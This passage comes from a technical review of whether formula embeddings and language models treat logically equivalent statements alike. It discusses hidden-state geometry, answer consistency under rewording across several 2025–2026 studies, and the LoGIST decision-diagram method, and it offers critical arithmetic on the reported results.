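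In the 2026 study, Candussio and colleagues trained a similar decoder on the distilled embeddings and reached a median cosine similarity of 0.869. They trained it for only a quarter as long as the earlier decoder, so the lower score may not mean that the embeddings contain less information. They describe the embeddings as invertible, but they again measured whether the decoded formula behaves like the original, not whether it is identical. Exact recovery may be partly possible, because the encoder gives equivalent formulas an average similarity of 0.966 instead of 1, and the differences could encode some of their syntax. If so, an encoder that matched the kernel better would be worse at returning the original formula.

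Parsert, Autherith and Kaliszyk (2020), in *Property Preserving Embedding of First-order Logic*, trained vectors to encode six properties of formulas, deliberately including both syntactic and semantic ones. Such vectors can suit a theorem prover, because the form of a statement may determine which rule applies next, but they cannot group all equivalent formulas together.

### Cost and the choice of inputs

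Exact truth tables soon become too long, and temporal logic has infinitely many signals, so larger problems require sampling. Candussio and colleagues measured the time and memory this takes for 2,000 formulas on one graphics processor. The kernel method took 3.0 seconds to evaluate the formulas on 1,000 signals, and the trained encoder took 2.2 seconds to embed them. With 16,000 signals, the kernel method needed 49 seconds and 123 gigabytes of memory, while the encoder's time and memory use stayed the same. The difference was larger for comparing all pairs of formulas, which took the kernel method 18 seconds with 1,000 signals and 435 seconds with 16,000, but took the encoder 2.3 seconds. These figures exclude training the encoder, which required evaluating the kernel for every batch.

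Sampling can also miss rare differences between formulas. A conjunction of ten variables is true under only one of 1,024 assignments, and 256 random assignments have a 78% chance of missing it. The formula then looks the same as one that is always false. PossibleWorldNet's drop to 73.4% on the massive test set may have a similar cause, since its 256 worlds correspond to about 0.03% of the assignments there.

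For temporal logic, the measured similarity between two formulas also depends on the choice of signals. Suppose the formulas are x ≥ 40 and x ≥ 50, where x is a temperature at a single moment. If the sampled temperatures are spread evenly between 10 and 30 degrees, both formulas are always false, and their kernel value is 0.98. If the temperatures range from 10 to 80 degrees, the value is 0.56. An encoder distilled from the first sample would place the two formulas almost together, even if it were later used on a machine that runs at 45 degrees, where the first formula is true and the second is false.

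## Studies of language models: hidden states and answers under equivalent rewording

The encoders in the earlier experiments learned from formulas, mostly with an objective that rewarded grouping them by meaning. A language model instead learns to predict the next token of a text, and its loss doesn't explicitly reward treating two wordings of a statement alike. Some researchers look for syntactic shortcuts in language models by comparing hidden states, the vectors a model computes for each token at each layer. Others reword a question and check whether the answer changes.

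Evidence from hidden states can disagree with evidence from answers. A model has to represent a text's wording to continue it in the same language and style, so equivalent statements could get distant vectors even in a model that reasons perfectly. Answers are easier to interpret because two equivalent questions have the same correct answer, so a model that answers them differently is wrong at least once.

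### Operators learned from formulas alone

Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021), in *AND does not mean OR*, studied whether a language model can learn the meanings of logical operators from formulas. Their artificial language had 5,000 variables and five interchangeable symbols for each of ¬, ∧ and ∨, so ∧₁ and ∧₄ both mean "and". If a model has learned the meanings, its vectors for the five "and" symbols should be closer to one another than to those for "or".

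The researchers generated four collections of text, each with 100,000 training sentences:

- The first contains any well-formed formula.
- The second leaves out contradictions such as a ∧ ¬a.
- For the third, a program picks two assignments to describe and two to exclude, then writes the shortest formula that is true under the first two and false under the others.
- The fourth is like the second, but after each formula comes an assignment that makes it true. For example, "a true, b false" could follow a ∧ ¬b.

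They trained two LSTMs and two transformers on each collection, with between 192,000 and 545,000 parameters. To test the vectors, they picked one symbol each for "and", "or" and "not" and matched each of the other 12 to whichever of the three had the closest vector. Random matching would score 33%. Vectors that separate "not" from the other two but don't distinguish "and" from "or" would score 67%, with all four remaining "not" symbols and half of the other eight matched correctly.

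All the models separated ¬ from the other operators, which they could do from form alone because ¬ takes one operand and the others take two. Only the smaller transformer, trained on the fourth collection, completely separated ∧ from ∨. For every model, the operators were hardest to tell apart after training on the first collection and easiest after training on the fourth. The transformers did better with the second collection than with the first, but the LSTMs did not. The third had no clear advantage over the second, but this comparison is uncertain because the third collection's formulas are shorter and less varied.

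If the generator used ∧ and ∨ equally often, all ten symbols for "and" and "or" would occur in the same places with the same frequency in the first collection, so no method could have learned from it which symbols belong together. Removing contradictions adds only a faint signal. Only about 0.8% of the well-formed formulas that the larger transformer generated after training on the first collection were contradictions, so there were probably few to remove. The assignments in the fourth collection are far more informative, because only "a true, b true" can follow a ∧ b, whereas three assignments can follow a ∨ b.

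Traylor and colleagues examined only the input vectors, which are the same for a given symbol in every sentence. They note that the models might distinguish ∧ from ∨ in higher layers. The models were also very small by present standards, though training on 500,000 sentences instead of 100,000 made little difference.

### Position and curvature of hidden states

In ordinary text, topic and wording vary together with logic. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, built a dataset of 2,430 sequences that varies them separately. They used GPT-5 to write 30 deduction templates of 8 to 16 steps and to express each one in 20 topics, such as weather and sports, and in English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

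The researchers fed each sequence to a language model step by step, keeping the earlier steps as context, and averaged the last layer's hidden states over the tokens of each step. A deduction of T steps thus becomes a path through T points y₁, …, y_T. They compared these paths by three properties:

- Position is the point yₜ itself.
- Velocity is the change from one step to the next, yₜ − yₜ₋₁.
- Curvature is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three points on the path. If the points lie almost on a line, the circle is huge and the curvature is close to zero.

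The table gives the average similarity between sequences that share a template, a topic or a language. The figures are cosines for position and velocity, and correlations for curvature.

| Model | What the sequences share | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Template | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
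| LLaMA3 8B | Template | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA3 8B | Topic | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA3 8B | Language | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, steps shuffled | Template | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, steps shuffled | Topic | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, steps shuffled | Language | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Position depends mostly on language and slightly more on topic than on template. Velocity and curvature depend most on the template. Four other models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, gave similar results. This pattern arises partly because, if a topic adds the same vector to every step, that vector cancels when one step is subtracted from the next.

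Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have internalised logic beyond surface form, but "logic" here means a template shared by sentences with different content, not logical equivalence. "If it rains, the street gets wet" and "If the team trains, it wins" share the template p ⇒ q but say different things. Rewriting p ⇒ q as ¬p ∨ q keeps the meaning but changes the template. A template is close to a syntax tree with the variable names removed, so it is part of surface form.

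Sequences from one template probably also have words such as "if", "or" and "not" in the same steps. A model that detected little more than these words could produce paths with similar curvature. Shuffling the steps does not rule this out, because it moves the words along with the logic. A better test would keep the topic fixed, replace individual steps with equivalent ones and check whether the curvature stays the same. The researchers also did not study the models' answers, so the results don't show whether curvature is related to correct reasoning.

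*Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to testing equivalence because it presents the same logic-circuit problems in 15 formats. In the last layer of Qwen3-32B, format accounted for 96.8% of the variance in the hidden states. According to the paper, a model that represented circuits independently of format would place versions of the same problem close together.

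The 96.8% shows that format dominates distances between hidden states, as it did in the worst encoders of 2017, but it does not show that the model lacks a representation of the problem. Suppose every hidden state were the sum of a large vector for the format and a small one for the problem. Nearest neighbours would then nearly always share a format, but subtracting each format's average would make the hidden states for all 15 versions of a problem identical. Later computations could use the small vector and ignore the large one.

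### Answers to rewritten questions

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, tested answers directly. Each question gives facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. A program rewrites only the rules. It can replace p ⇒ q with ¬p ∨ q, insert a double negation, or apply De Morgan's laws, which turn p ∨ q into ¬(¬p ∧ ¬q). The test set has one version for each kind of rewrite and a mixed version in which the program picks a kind at random for each reasoning step.

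In one example, Aurora contributes to film preservation if she collects videodisks or appreciates film history. Applying De Morgan's laws rewords the condition as "does not both fail to collect videodisks and fail to appreciate film history".

The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. The models changed 21.1% to 37.5% of their answers between the original and mixed versions, and accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points. Repeating the original questions also changes some answers, because the models generate text partly at random. According to Liu and colleagues, rewriting changed about 20 percentage points more answers than repetition did in all three models. If so, the model that changed 37.5% of its answers must have changed roughly 17% when the original questions were repeated.

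Explaining the equivalence laws in the prompt did not solve the problem. On the mixed version, it raised Gemini's accuracy from 67.7% to 70.4% and lowered Qwen's from 66.9% to 66.1%.

Some of the rewritten sentences are ambiguous. Replacing the implication in the Aurora example gives a sentence of the form "It is not the case that A or B, or C". The intended meaning is ¬(A ∨ B) ∨ C, but one could also read it as ¬(A ∨ B ∨ C). A model that chose the second reading would change its answer without making a logical mistake. Giving the same sentences to people would help determine how often this matters.

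### Whether the rewritten questions are just harder

Rewriting adds words and negations, so a model might make more mistakes because the questions are harder. Liu and colleagues argue that difficulty is not the main cause. They reason that harder questions would mostly change answers from right to wrong, but o3's answers changed almost equally in both directions. Between the mixed version and the one with rewritten implications, they went from right to wrong on 12.5% of questions and from wrong to right on 10.8%.

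This argument is weak because the difference between the two percentages is the difference in accuracy. For o3, accuracy on the two versions differs by 1.7 points, so they are about equally hard. But both versions are rewritten, and the relevant comparison is with the original. Where accuracy falls by 20 points, changes from right to wrong must exceed changes from wrong to right by 20 points, as we would expect if the rewritten version were harder.

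Two equally hard versions of the same questions can also produce many changes between right and wrong answers, in both directions. If a model gets 75% right on each version and its mistakes on one are unrelated to its mistakes on the other, it will go from right to wrong on 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19%, of the questions and from wrong to right on another 19%.

The comparison with repeated questions is stronger evidence. Qwen's answers differed between the mixed version and the one with rewritten implications on 19.2% of questions, but only 2.6% changed when the same question was repeated, so its mistakes depend on how the rules are worded. This does not establish the researchers' conclusion that the cause is a failure to recognise equivalence. A model could be consistent without comparing two wordings if it solved every question correctly. It could also recognise equivalent rules side by side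 but still be inconsistent because it lost track of negations in long sentences. Adding words and negations to the original rules without changing their logical form would help separate the effects of difficulty and form.

None of the three models was among the strongest available in late 2026. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Flash-Lite is a small, inexpensive version of Gemini 2.5.

### Two tests with somewhat newer models

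In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 3,091 pairs of questions from existing benchmarks. Claude changed the fewest answers (20.8%) and DeepSeek Reasoner the most (29.4%). The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most random variation, except on the two reasoning models, which did not allow it.

Some kinds of rewrite changed more answers than others. Averaged over the models, reordering, repeating or otherwise rearranging the premises changed 16.3% of answers, applying equivalence laws within formulas changed 24.8%, and rewriting the conclusion changed 33.8%. One rewrite of the conclusion adds a false alternative, such as "or five times five equals one", which keeps the truth value the same but makes the sentence strange.

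Replacing meaningful words with abstract symbols changed 33.1% of the models' answers. For example, "is a social media application" might become "has property P" throughout the question. The renamed formulas are not equivalent to the originals under the strict definition, but the correct answer stays the same because the premises and the conclusion change together. The changed answers suggest that the models also rely on vocabulary, a surface cue that Liu and colleagues' rewrites mostly preserve.

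Here too, rewriting made the questions harder. GPT-5.2 changed 26.8% of its answers, and its answers to 16.5% of all questions went from right to wrong. At most 10.3% went from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by at least 6.2 points. To check the test, the researchers sampled 360 of the changed answers and found that a bad translation or a reading error by the program explained only five. But a person checked only the 54 cases that GPT-5.4 had flagged, so any faults GPT-5.4 missed would not have been counted.

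*LGMT* (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026), a paper about the accompanying software, reports that 2,673 of the 3,091 pairs come from FOLIO, a public set of questions written by experts. The models may have seen some of the original questions during training. If so, memory would help them more with the original wording than with the new one, and some answers would have changed because the models lost this help.

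Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, found much more consistent answers. They wrote 350 basic questions and four variants of each, and counted a model as consistent on a question only if it got all five versions right. The next table gives the results as percentages. The last two columns show how often a model got both the original and a particular variant right. A contrapositive replaces "if P then Q" with "if not Q then not P".

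| Model | Original right | All five right | Contrapositive | De Morgan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 100 |
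| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 100 |

If mistakes were independent, a model with 97% accuracy on each version would get all five right only 86% of the time. GPT-5.4's 86.6% is therefore compatible with a low error rate on individual questions.

Both studies tested OpenAI's o4-mini. It changed 22.1% of its answers in the test by Zhou and colleagues but got all five versions right for 96.9% of Gu and Chen's questions. The most likely reason for the difference is that Gu and Chen's test is much easier. The model got 98.6% of the original questions right in their test, compared with 69.4% in Zhou and colleagues' test. Gu and Chen's examples include whether cats are mammals and whether the ground is wet when it is raining, and general knowledge is often enough to answer these in any wording. Consistency on such questions is therefore weak evidence of whether a model would cope with unfamiliar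 rules.

More reasoning effort brought GPT-5.4-mini close to the larger GPT-5.4. In GPT-5.4, it raised the share of groups with all five versions answered correctly from 50% to 94% for stacked negations but lowered it from 92% to 20% for questions about "all" and "some". On these, the model wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions, which Gu and Chen interpret as excessive caution. Excluding this category, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort got all five versions right in 97.7% of groups.

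Stacked negations pose a parity problem, so the improvement on them fits Hahn and Rofin's finding that transformers handle parity much more easily in steps. But prompting GPT-5.4 to think step by step did not change its overall consistency, so writing out steps is not the whole explanation.

### Decision diagrams

To make models more consistent, Liu and colleagues developed LoGIST, a method that gives a language model a vector computed from the logic of the question. The vector comes from a reduced ordered binary decision diagram, which represents a formula as a series of checks on its variables. For (a ∨ b) ∧ c, with the variables in alphabetical order, the diagram amounts to these instructions:

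1. Check a. If it is 1, go to step 3. If it is 0, go to step 2.
2. Check b. If it is 1, go to step 3. If it is 0, the result is 0.
3. Check c. The result is the value of c.

"Ordered" means that every path checks the variables in the same order. "Reduced" means that identical parts are merged and that the diagram leaves out any check whose outcome makes no difference. Here, two paths share step 3, and the path where a is 1 skips b. For a fixed order, two formulas have the same diagram exactly when they are equivalent, so (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c) leads to the same three steps. This makes the diagram a canonical form, like a truth table but often much shorter.

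LoGIST joins all the facts and rules of a question with ∧ and builds one diagram for the result, starting with the variables in the statement being tested. In the Aurora example, the first check is whether she contributes to film preservation, and if she does not, the result is 0. The facts and rules therefore cannot all be true unless she contributes, so they entail that she does. Building the diagram thus answers the question, and because the tested statement's variables come first, the answer can be read from the first check.

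### From the diagram to the language model

An encoder turns the diagram into a vector. Each check's initial vector is the average of the token vectors for its variable. The encoder then passes information along the branches from the first check to the two possible results, using different weights for the 0 and 1 branches. Finally, it combines the vectors of the two results into one.

The encoder is trained with InfoNCE on pairs of diagrams. Two diagrams match if they have the same shape, including which branches are 0 and which are 1. Hard negatives are similar in size but differ in shape. Matching ignores variable names, so it is looser than equivalence and pairs a ∧ b with c ∧ d. This trains the encoder to capture the pattern of a deduction, much like the templates in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, while the language model has to get the subject matter from the text.

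After this training, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a small network to map its output to vectors of the size the language model uses. At every eighth layer, the language model then updates its token vectors H using the mapped vector h:

H̃ = H + tanh(α) · W_O · Attn(Q, K, V).

The queries Q come from the tokens, and the keys K and values V come from h. The number α is learned and controls how much h contributes. Attention normally distributes weight among several vectors, but here there is only one, so it always gets a weight of 1. The formula therefore simplifies to

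H̃ = H + tanh(α) · W_O · W_V · h.

Every token gets the same addition. The researchers describe attention as a way for the model to use logical information selectively, but with a single vector it can't select between tokens, so any selection has to happen in later layers.

### Consistency without much more accuracy

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,500 questions whose rules were all ordinary if-then statements, then tested it on rewritten questions. They used three training methods. One was supervised training, in which the model imitates worked solutions. The other two, PPO and GRPO, are reinforcement learning methods that in this study reward correct final answers. GRPO also compares several attempts at the same question. The table gives the results, in percent, for the mixed rewrites.

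| Training | Changed answers | Changed answers, with LoGIST | Accuracy | Accuracy, with LoGIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 19.0 | 15.8 | 63.5 | 65.1 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.9 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| GRPO | 37.1 | 16.6 | 62.7 | 66.8 |

With GRPO, LoGIST cut the share of changed answers by more than half but raised accuracy by only 4.1 points, so many of the newly consistent answers must be wrong. On the original questions, accuracy was 70.2% without LoGIST and 73.0% with it. If all these figures come from the same runs, the model gave the same wrong answer to both versions of at most 15.0% of the questions without LoGIST and at least 16.6% with it.

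Consistency should improve somewhat whatever the encoder has learned, because equivalent versions of a question have the same diagram and the language model therefore gets the same extra vector for both. If the model relied on that vector alone, its answers would never change. They still change in 16.6% of cases, so the wording still affects the answer. Since the diagram contains the solution, the small gain in accuracy suggests that the model extracts little of the solution from the vector.

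Providing the diagram as text worked less well. With supervised training, adding a written description of the diagram to the prompt raised the share of changed answers on mixed rewrites from 19.0% to 21.3%, while accuracy stayed almost the same, at 63.9%. The model evidently did not learn to read the solution from the description. The researchers conclude that LoGIST's benefit comes from how it encodes the diagram, not just from access to it.

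A test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, supports this. Accuracy on mixed rewrites was 59.0% with GRPO alone, 59.5% with LoGIST using an untrained encoder, and 62.0% with LoGIST using the contrastively trained encoder. The additional weights therefore explain little of the gain in accuracy. The researchers don't report the share of changed answers for the untrained encoder, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in consistency comes from adding the same vector to both versions.

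These results use diagrams built from each question's exact formulas, which are not available for ordinary text. When Llama-3.1-8B translated the questions into formulas instead, 73.6% of its translations of the mixed rewrites had the correct structure. With these translations, accuracy with GRPO was 65.6%, compared with 66.8% with the exact formulas and 62.7% without LoGIST. On FOLIO, where the researchers kept the encoder trained on generated questions, LoGIST raised accuracy with GRPO from 62.1% to 65.0%.
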